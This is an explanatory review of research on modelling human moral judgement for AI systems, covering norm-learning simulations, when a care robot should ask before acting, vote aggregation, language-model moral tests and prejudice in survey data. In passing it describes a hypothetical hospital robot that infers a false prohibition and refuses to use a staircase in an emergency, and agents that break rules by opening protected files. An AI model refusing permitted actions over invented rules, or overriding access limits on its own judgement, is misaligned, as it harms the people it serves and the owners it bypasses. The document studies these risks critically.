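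Other false rules would matter more. The learner came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The experienced agents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river so regularly that it seldom got that dirty. A lack of tests alone should not make a rule more probable. The learner may have taken the cleaning as evidence of the ban, because agents under such a ban would have an extra reason to keep the river clean.

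The learner made the opposite mistake about the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. Its average confidence in this rule was only 0.4 after 300 steps, probably because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay. A learner can be badly misled if it overestimates how often farmers who must pay manage to do so. Suppose, for example, that they succeed on 30% of occasions, and that farmers with no obligation pay on 10%. Three payments on ten occasions then favour the obligation by about 5 to 1. A learner that expects farmers who must pay to succeed 90% of the time would treat the same record as evidence against the obligation, by more than 6,000 to 1.

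### Good rules, forgotten rules and pointless rules

The group collected more reward and far fewer apple fields became barren when the experienced agents followed the five rules than when they followed none. Cleaning the river helped most, while bans on picking apples in sparse areas had little effect. This is evidence that the rules helped the group, but only weak evidence that learning them did, since three of the four agents knew them from the start. Replacing the learner with an agent that could not learn would have shown how much its learning contributed.

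Another experiment tested whether rules outlive the agents who know them. The world contained six agents, two in each role, and three of them knew the rules at the start. Whenever an agent died, a newcomer with no knowledge of the rules replaced it. The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. At that lifespan the group forgot all its obligations, and lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them.

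A newcomer can learn a general prohibition from all five of the others, but its role's obligations from only one. Oldenburg and Tan also suspect that sampling was part of the cause, because agents chose their rules anew every 10 steps and dropped any task whose rule they did not draw again. If an obligation takes two of these periods to fulfil, an agent that gives it a probability of 0.9 will finish 81% of the time, and one that gives it 0.5 will finish 25% of the time. Each abandoned attempt lowers the probability that observers give the obligation, which makes them less likely to fulfil it too.

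Language-model agents also differ in what they pass on to later generations. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes simulations in which cooperation rose over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined among those based on GPT-4o.

In a further experiment, the same feedback created rules among three learners that started with none and used sampling. With 68 candidate rules, each given a probability of 0.05, an agent began by obeying three or four at random. When the others saw it give something up for no apparent reason, they became more confident that a rule existed and obeyed it more often themselves. After 300 steps, the agents had converged on a shared set of rules without any punishment.

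Many of these rules were useless. The ban on moving when the river is over 55% dirty emerged in 8 of the 13 runs (the paper's table says "0.61%", which must mean 61%), and a ban on moving while facing east emerged in 6. A useful rule, which obliges egalitarians to clean the river, also emerged in 8 runs. Oldenburg and Tan think pointless rules persist partly because an agent that believes in a rule loses something by breaking it, even if the rule benefits nobody. They expect better rules to emerge if agents choose more strategically which rules to obey.

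Rules can also emerge among people as they pass on what they have learned. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) reports five studies, with 3,688 participants in total, in which weak biases in how people teach and infer were enough to produce rules. These results support the idea that transmission can create rules, but not the specific mechanism in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation.

### Later attempts

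In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent pointless rules by having agents test each rule in practice. In each run, which used data from a Russian vertigo clinic, simulated doctors had to pick out two real protocols, such as using three standard diagnostic tests, from a list that also contained six made-up rules. They learned both protocols without becoming confident in any false rule. But the simulation rewarded agents for following the real protocols and penalised them for violations, so they could discover which rules were real by trying them, whereas in a real clinic the benefit of a correct rule may take years to appear.

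Language models can consider rules that no designer has listed, but they seem to make less use of other agents' behaviour. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in simulated cafés, shops and other places, each with one arbitrary rule, and a red cross marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps of learning, Claude Opus 5 completed a new task without a violation in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7% of tests, so it had more trouble learning rules than following them. The human score was 88%, but this counts only the best performance on each rule, so a typical person would do worse.

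The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from those of others, and hardly at all from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this rule without penalty, but revised the inference only when it received a penalty itself. A Bayesian learner with the settings that Cranefield and colleagues chose would have cut the odds of such a rule by a factor of 50 after a single unpunished violation. Newer models may do better, and the researchers who tested these models did not run a Bayesian learner on the same task.

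Language models can also mistake habits for rules. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joined a debate in which the other agents shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Some members also had personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied the quirks along with the rule, even when this used up words it needed for its answer. Children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when they lose something by it.

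A different approach has succeeded with people. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in which 96 participants controlled either a pedestrian or a car at a crossing. They compared encounters that went well with those that went badly and identified three principles, including making it clear early who will go first. An artificial agent that used these principles in live encounters with people scored nearly four times as much as a baseline agent, and 43% more than pairs of people did. Because the researchers found the principles themselves, the experiment shows that knowing a group's unwritten expectations is useful but does not show that a machine can infer them unaided.

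### False rules outside the simulation

A hospital robot could make the same mistakes as Oldenburg and Tan's learner. If nurses never use a certain staircase because it is far from the wards, the robot might infer that staff are forbidden to use it, and refuse to use it in an emergency. If staff on a busy ward often fail to answer call bells on time, the robot might conclude that nobody has to answer them.

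False prohibitions are especially hard to correct. A robot that wrongly believes it must not use a staircase never finds out that nobody would mind, and people may not notice that it avoids the stairs. If it instead wrongly believes it must do something, people will see it act and someone may object. If several robots with the same false prohibition watch one another, each one's restraint will strengthen the others' belief in it, as happened among the agents that started with no rules.

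The learner also assumes that a rule binds everyone in the roles it names. Partington and colleagues found that human learners instead use the pattern of violations to judge whether a rule covers everyone or only one group. A robot that cannot do this might apply a religious community's dietary rules to every patient.

A fixed threshold is also dangerous because it ignores how much harm breaking a rule would do. A thresholding robot would disregard a rule that had a 0.9 probability of existing, whether the rule concerned where to park a trolley or who may receive a drug. The formula for R′ handles this better. If breaking a rule has a cost of 100, even a 0.4 probability that the rule exists gives an expected cost of 40, which is enough to outweigh most reasons for breaking it. But the formula needs these costs as inputs, and watching people obey a rule does not reveal how much harm would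 follow if they stopped.

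## Ways to build such a model into an AI system

A robot that is unsure what people expect of it can often ask them, but one that asked about everything would take up too much of their time to be much help. The robot could use a Bayesian model of moral judgement to predict how likely the people affected are to endorse an action, and so decide when a question is worthwhile.

### When to ask

Suppose a robot that helps an elderly woman, Edith, finds an urgent-looking letter while she is out. Opening it is worth 1 if Edith would endorse that and −3 if she would not. Leaving the letter alone is worth 0. Phoning her costs 0.2 but reveals her answer, so the robot then opens the letter only if she agrees. If p is the probability that she would endorse opening it, the expected values are

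open: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

phone first: p − 0.2

leave it: 0

Phoning is better than leaving the letter when p is above 0.2, and better than opening it unasked when p is below 2.8/3, or about 0.93.

| p | Open | Phone first | Leave it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.60 | −0.10 | 0 | Leave it |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | Phone first |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | Phone first |
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0 | Open |

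A module that gave only the likelier answer would output "yes" in all of the last three rows. If the robot could not reach Edith, it should open the letter whenever p was above 0.75.

The probabilities also have to be accurate. If the module gives 0.97 when the true figure is 0.80, the robot opens the letter and gains 0.2 on average, when phoning would have gained 0.6. Kim and colleagues measured how often their model predicted the right answer, which does not show whether its probabilities are accurate enough for this purpose. The model also cannot supply the values 1, −3 and 0.2, so a designer or Edith has to choose them.

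*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a moral module that ranks reasons instead of using probabilities. In its therapy example, the reason to follow a patient's explicit wishes can take priority over the reason to protect the patient's private data. A ranking makes the verdict easy to explain, but it doesn't show how likely the patient is to agree, so the system can't use it to decide whether asking the patient is worth the trouble.

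### Disagreement and ignorance

A 0.70 probability of approval can mean that 30% of people object, or that the model has too little data for a reliable estimate. Suppose two care-home companies each want a single policy on whether robots may open residents' letters. In one company's survey, 700 of 1,000 residents approved, and in the other's, six of eight did. If every level of approval is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next resident approves is 0.70 for both companies.

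The difference hardly matters for a robot that serves one resident, because the robot should ask that resident in either case, but it does matter for the policy. With the values from Edith's case, the policy does more good than harm only if more than 75% of residents approve. The chance of that is less than one in a thousand for the first company but about 40% for the second, so the second company should ask more people before deciding.

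In their model of moral labels, Skorski and Landowska use the standard terms "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from human disagreement and "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from the limits of the model. A hierarchical model can estimate both because it infers how much people vary and how uncertain each estimate is. A single probability from a language model combines the two kinds of uncertainty.

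More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. After 1,000 answers, the first company knows almost exactly how many residents object, but it still has to decide how much weight to give their objections.

### Combining many people's values

Kim and colleagues left this problem out of their model. They suggest the method in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* as a complement. In that method, researchers collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes, learn a set of weights for each person, and average the weights. In an emergency, the car chooses the outcome with the highest utility under the averaged weights, but only if it has no technical way to avoid the accident and the law does not dictate the choice.

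The system averages the 1.3 million individual models in advance because a car has no time to poll them all. Averaging also makes the choice of voting rule almost irrelevant. The researchers proved that the outcome with the highest average utility would win under most common rules applied to the averaged model. The decision to average therefore affects minorities more than the choice of voting rule does.

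On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights gave the same result as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging lost little. The test does not show that the individual models predict people's votes accurately, and each person had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with ten features, the learned models picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per person and 92.4% after 100.

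The researchers recommend Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model to compensate for the shortage of answers. It should make the models more accurate overall, but partial pooling can also reverse a dissenter's vote. Suppose the group norm for some feature is 0.5, and one member's few answers suggest a weight of −0.5. If the member's own answers count for 20% of the estimate, the estimated weight is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the model votes with the majority on that person's behalf.

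Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to a minority even when the weights are correct. They imagine two groups whose members all share their group's weights. The weights of each group form an arrow, and the wider the angle θ between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the arrows are equally long and the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average points at an angle φ from the majority's arrow, where

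tan φ = α·sin θ / (1 − α + α·cos θ)

When all kinds of dilemma are equally common, the minority prevails in a fraction φ/θ of disputed dilemmas. The table gives this fraction for two minority sizes.

| Choices on which the groups agree | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 28% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 26% | 7.0% |
| 33% | 21% | 4.8% |
| 17% | 13% | 2.3% |

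Averaging always gives the minority less than its proportionate share, and the minority loses most when its views differ most from the majority's. Averaging is still milder than a majority vote on each dilemma, which would give the minority nothing.

Feffer and colleagues also consider people who misreport their values. The majority can cancel out the minority's influence by exaggerating in the opposite direction. When neither group can do better by changing its strategy, the majority wins every dispute. Millions of visitors to a website are unlikely to coordinate in this way, but a few dozen members of a committee might. An alternative is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's weights. Nobody then gains by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, but someone with extreme views will occasionally decide who lives.

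Minorities can also get their share over a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies voting rules which guarantee that a group that makes up 30% of voters, and always agrees, will approve of at least 30% of the decisions. One of these rules divides a fixed load equally among the supporters of each winning option, and picks the option that keeps the largest total load on any voter as small as possible. If ten voters are always split seven to three, the three get the option they want in three decisions out of ten.

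The researchers trained a model on each country's Moral Machine answers and let the models vote. When the countries disagreed, the resulting decisions satisfied them more equally than those of a single global model. Giving each country one vote is debatable, because a small country then has as much influence as India. Taking turns suits some decisions better than others. A charity that disappoints one group of volunteers this week can make it up to them next week, but two identical car accidents would end differently depending on whose turn it was.

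### Language models that supply the inputs

All these systems need a description of the situation in the model's own terms, such as two adults crossing on red. A language model can produce this description from ordinary text. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine introduced this idea in a 2023 workshop paper and tested it in a 2024 paper with the same main title, *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*.

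They used 148 short scenarios in which someone breaks a rule by cutting in line, damaging a neighbour's property or jumping into a pool. GPT-4 rated the features of each scenario, such as what it would cost to repair the damage. The researchers then passed the ratings either to a simple regression or to an existing model of moral judgement. For property damage, that model is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ·(offer − β·cost)))

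where the offer is what the stranger pays, γ sets how sharply judgements respond, and β sets how much compensation people expect for each dollar of damage.

| Who chose the features | Who rated them | What made the prediction | Correct verdicts | Average error in predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Regression | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Regression | 84.1% | 0.10 |
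| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Existing models | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Psychologists | People | Existing models | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The hybrids were no better than GPT-4 at predicting the majority's verdict, but much better at predicting how many people would accept an act. Part of this advantage comes from the regressions, which the researchers fitted to people's judgements, whereas GPT-4 alone had no such data. (The pool scenarios had no existing model, so a regression stood in for one.)

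The hybrid improved most on GPT-4 in the fishing hook story, where the structured model was universalization. Its average error was 0.13, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4 alone. When people's own estimates of the damage replaced GPT-4's, the error fell to 0.06. GPT-4's estimates followed the story exactly, with no harm until the number of hooks reached the threshold, while people expected some harm before that. Kwon and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is "too accurate" for the task. Its accuracy is a drawback for predicting what people will say, which requires knowing their mistaken beliefs as well as their values, but a system needs accurate estimates to act well on those values.

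The language model can also get the inputs wrong. In COMETH, the system built by Morlat and colleagues, a language model first groups scenarios that describe the same kind of act. On a scale where 1 is perfect grouping and 0 is chance, the model Mistral scored 0.89 with its best prompt but 0.75 with the prompt that worked best across models. An error at this stage carries through to the verdict even if the structured model is sound.

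None of these structured models uses Bayes' rule. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a Model Synthesis Architecture that is closer to the Bayesian approach. A language model reads a description of a situation and writes a small probabilistic program for it, listing what is uncertain and how that affects what people observe. Ordinary software then calculates the posterior.

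For Edith's letter, the program might start with a probability of 0.6 that she would endorse opening it. Suppose she has asked the robot to open a bill before, and the probability of such a request is 0.5 if she is happy for it to open her post and 0.1 if she is not. The posterior is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04), or 0.88, so the robot should still phone. After two such requests it is 0.97, and the robot should open the letter. But if Edith had mislaid her glasses on both days, the requests are weak evidence of what she wants. A program that leaves out this possibility will get the wrong probability even if its arithmetic is correct.

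In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) use probabilistic programs to teach language models instead of consulting the programs each time. They generated almost 15,000 scenarios about sport, healthcare and everyday matters, calculated posteriors for them, and trained two small language models to reproduce the full distributions. After training, the models came closer to the posteriors on new kinds of scenario. They also agreed better with human judgements about sport and gave better-calibrated answers on outside tests, which suggests that they had learned more than how to imitate the programs. The scenarios did not concern morality, so the method has not been tested on moral predictions.

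A more basic obstacle is knowing what the structured model should contain. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that most moral situations have no worked-out model, and that nobody knows how a system should choose when several models exist.

### Bargains, stored weights and rules

Resource-rational contractualism, one answer to the problem of choice, holds that people approximate what all affected parties would agree to, using simpler methods when more accurate ones would take too much effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems do the same. The most accurate method is for the people affected to negotiate. A system could save effort by simulating the negotiation, or save more by relying on the results of earlier ones. These results can be rules or welfare weights, which set how much each person's interests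 count. The weights on kin or on all people in the 2017 learning model could serve as stored weights, although Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default.

The system chooses the method m that maximises

E[Π Δu(i, x) − C(m, x)]

Here x is the arrangement that the method leads to, Δu(i, x) is how much person i gains from it compared with no cooperation, and C is the cost of using the method. Π means that the gains are multiplied together. The product favours arrangements that benefit everyone. For example, gains of 3 and 3 give 9, while gains of 5 and 1 give 5. E is the expected value, used because the system is unsure what people want. A Bayesian model could supply the probabilities needed to calculate it.

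Suppose that following a rule benefits nobody and takes 0.1 units of effort, while simulating a bargain takes 1 unit. With probability q, the bargain will reveal an exception that gives two people gains of 4 and 2. Following the rule is then worth −0.1 and simulating the bargain is worth 8q − 1, where 8 is the product of the two gains, so bargaining is the better choice when q is above about 0.11. The same reasoning applies to asking Edith, because the value of her information must also be weighed against the burden of getting it.

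The formula needs refinement. If two people lose 4 and 2, the product is also 8, so the system has to exclude arrangements that leave someone worse off. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Halving the unit doubles every gain and cost but quadruples the product of two gains, so the threshold for q falls to 0.06 even though the situation is the same. Levine and colleagues describe the formula as one way of making their idea precise, and they do not calculate it in their experiment.

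For the experiment, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to help write 120 easy and 120 hard cases in which an AI agent could break a rule. In one case, the agent needs a protected file and cannot contact the file's owner. In the hard cases, breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everyone. In the easy cases, it does more harm and benefits only the rule-breaker. Four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) judged the cases under four prompts.

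| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Output used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Noticeably less accurate | Very little |
| Apply the obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Little |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose between rules and bargaining | Nearly perfect | Between the two methods | Between the two methods |

The prompt to choose a method helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. So language models can match their effort to the case when a prompt tells them how. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that people put in more effort as the stakes rose, but only mixed evidence that language models did.

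The accuracy figures show less than they seem to, because Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, according to what would benefit everyone, and no other people judged the cases. Breaking the rule was the correct answer in every hard case and in no easy one. The bargaining prompt told models to look for the greatest mutual benefit and to ignore prior assumptions about rights, which is almost the definition of a correct answer, so the near-perfect score with that prompt shows that the models followed instructions. A harder test would include cases where a bargain seems to benefit everyone but the absent person would object. Such cases matter because an agent that can decide to open protected files is dangerous if it misjudges the owner.

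Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, also treat moral reasoning as a problem of limited resources, but they ask what makes a situation demanding. A system can represent more of the people affected or trace the consequences further ahead, and with fixed resources it has to trade one against the other. They conclude that a machine with more computing power than people have should extend its reasoning in both directions rather than copy human shortcuts. Their paper is purely theoretical, but it raises a practical concern about storing human rules in a machine, because some of those rules may exist only because people had no time to think.

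### Values written in plain language

Leading developers currently describe the values they want in ordinary prose instead. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, lists five: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models.

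Such a text influences a model through training. Levine and colleagues summarise Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI. A language model answers a request, criticises its answer using the constitution and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. An AI system then judges the model's new answers against the constitution, and the developers use these judgements as a reward for further training.

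Anyone can read a written specification and object to it, and it can apply to situations that no list of features covers. But it contains no numbers, so a reader cannot tell from the word "care" how much inconvenience to one person outweighs a small risk to another, and the text gives no probability that Edith would want her letter opened. Its values also come from a company, whereas Kim and colleagues' weights come from the public. The two approaches could work together, with a written text setting limits and a statistical model estimating what particular people want within them.

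*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, published in April 2026, suggests how current training affects moral choices. It describes tests of six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on stories in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. For each story, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would, which made 1,296 prompts in total.

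On average, the models rated reporting as right more than 90% of the time and chose to report about as often. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. So the models took account of loyalty when predicting what people would do, but it had little effect on their own choices. A smaller comparison of open models suggests that the later stages of training contribute to this gap.

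The researchers see the gap as a possible source of insensitive advice. The gap isn't clearly a fault, because people who fail to report a brother's crime may think they should have. The study provides little evidence about whether the predictions are right. Four annotators judged whether the crime should be reported in 80 of the stories. The models' predictions of behaviour correlated well with their answers, but the annotators had not judged whether people would report it.

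Anyone who builds a predictive module faces the same ambiguity. Edith might open a neighbour's letter herself, think it wrong to do so, and still be glad if the robot opened hers. A designer has to decide whether the module should predict what Edith would do, what she would think wrong, or what she would be glad for the robot to do, and then collect data on that.

No deployed AI system is publicly known to make moral decisions with a Bayesian model of people's values. Chandak and colleagues describe the voting systems for cars, kidney exchanges and food donations as proofs of concept. The food project, with the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue, came closest to practical use. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs of options. The models built from their answers predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. With that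 many answers from each person, the group average adds little to the predictions.

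## Whether predicted human judgement should guide a machine

Once designers know which of Edith's judgements they want to predict, they still have to decide what a machine may do with the prediction. In a hospital with one kidney and two suitable patients, a model of moral judgement could predict whether the public would accept a new transplant policy, advise the doctors who choose between the patients, or make the choice itself. An argument against letting the model choose may not apply to the other uses.

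### Why a machine might need such predictions

A machine that works among people has to anticipate what they will accept, whatever its designers believe about ethics. If a robot's behaviour outrages patients, the hospital will stop using it, even if an ethicist could defend everything it did. Awad and colleagues set up the Moral Machine to measure which principles society expects machines to follow.

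People can also inspect inferred weights and argue about them. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the Ethics Commission's expert report for Germany's transport minister, recommends publishing the guidance for programming automated vehicles and having an independent body review it. A published weight on obesity would give a rejected patient something definite to challenge, unlike a doctor's private hunch.

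No one has an agreed moral theory to build into a machine in place of predicted human judgement. Levine and colleagues favour a target based on agreement partly because it avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the rest. They accept that utilitarians or religious believers might choose a different target. This disagreement leaves designers without a complete theory, but they can still build in some limits without consulting a survey. For example, no major moral theory today would let a hospital favour patients of one race.

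### What people judge and what is right

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. A designer who concludes that a machine should do something because 80% of people would approve takes the same unexplained step. In a society that kept slaves, an accurate model of free people's opinions would often have predicted approval of slavery.

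*The Immoral Machine* (2019), a reply to Awad and colleagues, calls their assumptions about cars, morality and the law "breathtakingly reckless". It attacks the plan to find out what the public would prefer, claim popular acceptance on that basis, and program vehicles accordingly. Popular acceptance is worth having, but a popular policy can still be wrong.

Defenders can reply that the target was always what people would judge after reflection and knowing the facts, rather than their first answers. Levine and colleagues separate the target from the method in this way, taking as their ideal the agreement that rational people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. On this view, a survey answer is fallible evidence of what someone would agree to.

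Structured models make part of this idealisation possible because they can represent people's values separately from their factual beliefs. Suppose the residents of a care home reject a robot that would lift them out of bed. They value getting up without a wait at 1 and a fall at −20, and they believe the robot drops one person in ten. Their expected utility is 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the same values give 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so informed residents would probably accept the robot. A system that predicts only verdicts has no separate belief to correct. The modeller must measure beliefs as well as choices, because a refusal could result from either the residents' values or their beliefs.

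Correcting values is harder. A possible method is internal alignment, in which the 2017 model's learner fits its principles to its feelings for particular people. This resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, where a person revises both principles and judgements about cases until they fit. But the model's learner revises only its principles. Ben's love for Carla makes him value outsiders more, hatred would make him value them less, and the formula counts both changes as gains in consistency. Someone reflecting well might ask whether Carla deserved the hatred. To model that, the learner would need an account of which feelings ought to survive reflection, which is a large part of the moral theory that designers lack.

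Researchers also can't observe ideal judgement to check a prediction of it. At best, they can compare people's views before and after serious discussion. Levine and colleagues mention citizens' assemblies, which often have a representative sample of the population deliberate over a case and suggest a policy.

A model can accurately predict people's moral judgements even when those judgements are wrong. A hospital that wants to know whether a policy will cause protests needs people's actual opinions, including the mistaken ones. An adviser can also safely report these opinions if it says "most patients would object" rather than "it would be wrong". The problem arises when a machine acts on the prediction, because the judgement it follows may be mistaken. Language models trained on people's ratings have the same problem as Bayesian models, and so do referendums.

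### Copying prejudice

Respondents to the Moral Machine tended to save the young rather than the old, the fit rather than the overweight, and executives rather than the homeless. A model that predicts their answers more accurately will also reproduce these preferences more closely.

Germany's Ethics Commission excluded most of them in the 20 rules it published in June 2017, over a year before the survey's results appeared. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a Catholic bishop.

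| Preference in the survey | The commission's rules for unavoidable accidents |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Cars must accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people |
| More lives over fewer | General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" |
| Young over old | Forbidden |
| Women over men | Forbidden |
| Fit over overweight | Forbidden, as a distinction by physical constitution |
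| High status over low | Forbidden, as a distinction by personal features, though the rule's examples do not include status |

Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, said in an interview with his university, TUM, that a car must not choose between a child and an older person based on their characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable (*World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*).

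The commission also argues that nobody can program responses to true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, in a way that is beyond ethical question. It says that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame. Courts decide this afterwards, based on the particular circumstances. Excusing someone who had a split second to react is different from giving permission in advance, as a programmer would have to do. Some respondents who chose to swerve may have meant only that they would forgive a driver for swerving, and a model trained on their answers cannot distinguish this from permission.

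Critics of the survey made related points. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?*, published the same day as the results, called the preferences for executives and for the fit troubling. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) drew attention to the old, overweight and homeless people who lose out under the survey's results. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to Nature *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, also objected to the project's effect on the public.

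The best reply is that predicting a prejudice does not mean endorsing it. A hospital might want to know that the public undervalues obese patients so that it can protect them. If the model has readable weights, a designer can also set the weight on status to zero before the machine acts, which is much harder in a neural network.

Deleting a feature's weight may not remove the preference it produced, because a related feature can have a similar effect. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney, and many of them used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. Life expectancy can also stand in for age. If designers delete the weight on age but keep a weight of 0.1 on each year of life that a transplant would add, a 30-year-old who would gain 25 years still scores 1.5 more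 than a 65-year-old who would gain 10.

Favouring younger patients is not obviously a prejudice. Almost all the interviewees brought up age without prompting, mainly because younger patients have longer to benefit or a better chance of surviving surgery, though some worried about discrimination. Giving weight to age might be defensible when allocating kidneys but not when programming self-driving cars. A table of weights doesn't show this difference, so somebody has to examine the reasons behind each weight.

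People would themselves remove some of the weights that a model infers from forced choices. Given the option, almost all of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equal treatment to choosing between men and women. But asking the public does not help with a prejudice that most people would defend.

A machine that only gives advice can still spread prejudice. If a doctor tends to favour thin patients, an assistant that has learned to predict the doctor's choices will recommend favouring them too. Language models that learn from human judgements carry the same risk, and they have no table of weights that people could check for prejudice.

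### Answers that change

A person's values can be modelled only if they are stable for long enough to measure. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this stability by asking people the same questions repeatedly over two weeks. In each of up to ten sessions, participants read descriptions of 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, excluding those who answered fewer than half the questions.

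Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as how often a person gave their own more common answer. Stability was about 99% in both studies for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. In the larger study, it was between 86% and 88% for the three controversial pairs, and only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. They cite earlier research on trolley-style dilemmas in which 8–20% of people reversed their verdict.

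People do not seem to change their answers out of carelessness. On one controversial pair of patients, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they changed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it again. They changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

The softmax choice rule predicts this pattern. With β = 1, a person whose utilities for two patients differ by 1.8 will choose the one with the higher utility 86% of the time, without any change in values. (Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would score about 59%, because the measure counts whichever answer is more common.) So unstable answers do not by themselves refute a model that already includes noise.

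Boerstler and colleagues believe that how people decide also changes between sessions. They trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| The same person in different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
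| An imaginary person who always applies the same rules | 88.3% | 88.6% |

People agree with themselves only about six percentage points more than with strangers, but the comparison is uneven. The models compared between people learned from all of each person's sessions, while those compared within one person learned from one session each, which makes them less accurate and lowers their agreement. The imaginary person also never makes an error. A real person with fixed weights but noisy choices would fall below 88% too, so the table is weak evidence that people's weights change.

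The larger study allows a better test, because each repeated pair appeared twice per session. If a person has fixed weights and picks one patient in a pair 86% of the time, any two of their answers to that pair should match about 76% of the time, whether or not they come from the same session. If the weights drift from day to day, answers from the same session should match more often than answers from different sessions.

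Even harmless noise in people's judgements is a problem when a machine uses them to make decisions. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who wavers between two patients may simply be indifferent, but the result still matters to the patients. Averaging over many people reduces the noise but doesn't solve the problem. On one pair, participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, which is a weak basis for deciding who stays on dialysis. A lottery might be fairer than a model that always picks the patient with such a narrow lead.

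Noise also slows learning. Close calls reveal the most about a person's weights, but people's answers to them are the least stable. Active learning, which chooses each question for the information it should yield, will often pick close calls. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that designers should first consider how much they expect people's preferences and answers to vary.

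Keswani and colleagues found in interviews that not all changes in people's moral judgements are random noise. They asked 20 participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to explain their choices aloud. Four changed an opinion during the conversation, and six said they were uncertain or lacked confidence, in some cases because they wanted more information about the patients. Two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter when they had to give reasons. With so few volunteers, the share of Americans who would change an opinion in such an interview could be anywhere from under 10% to about 40%.

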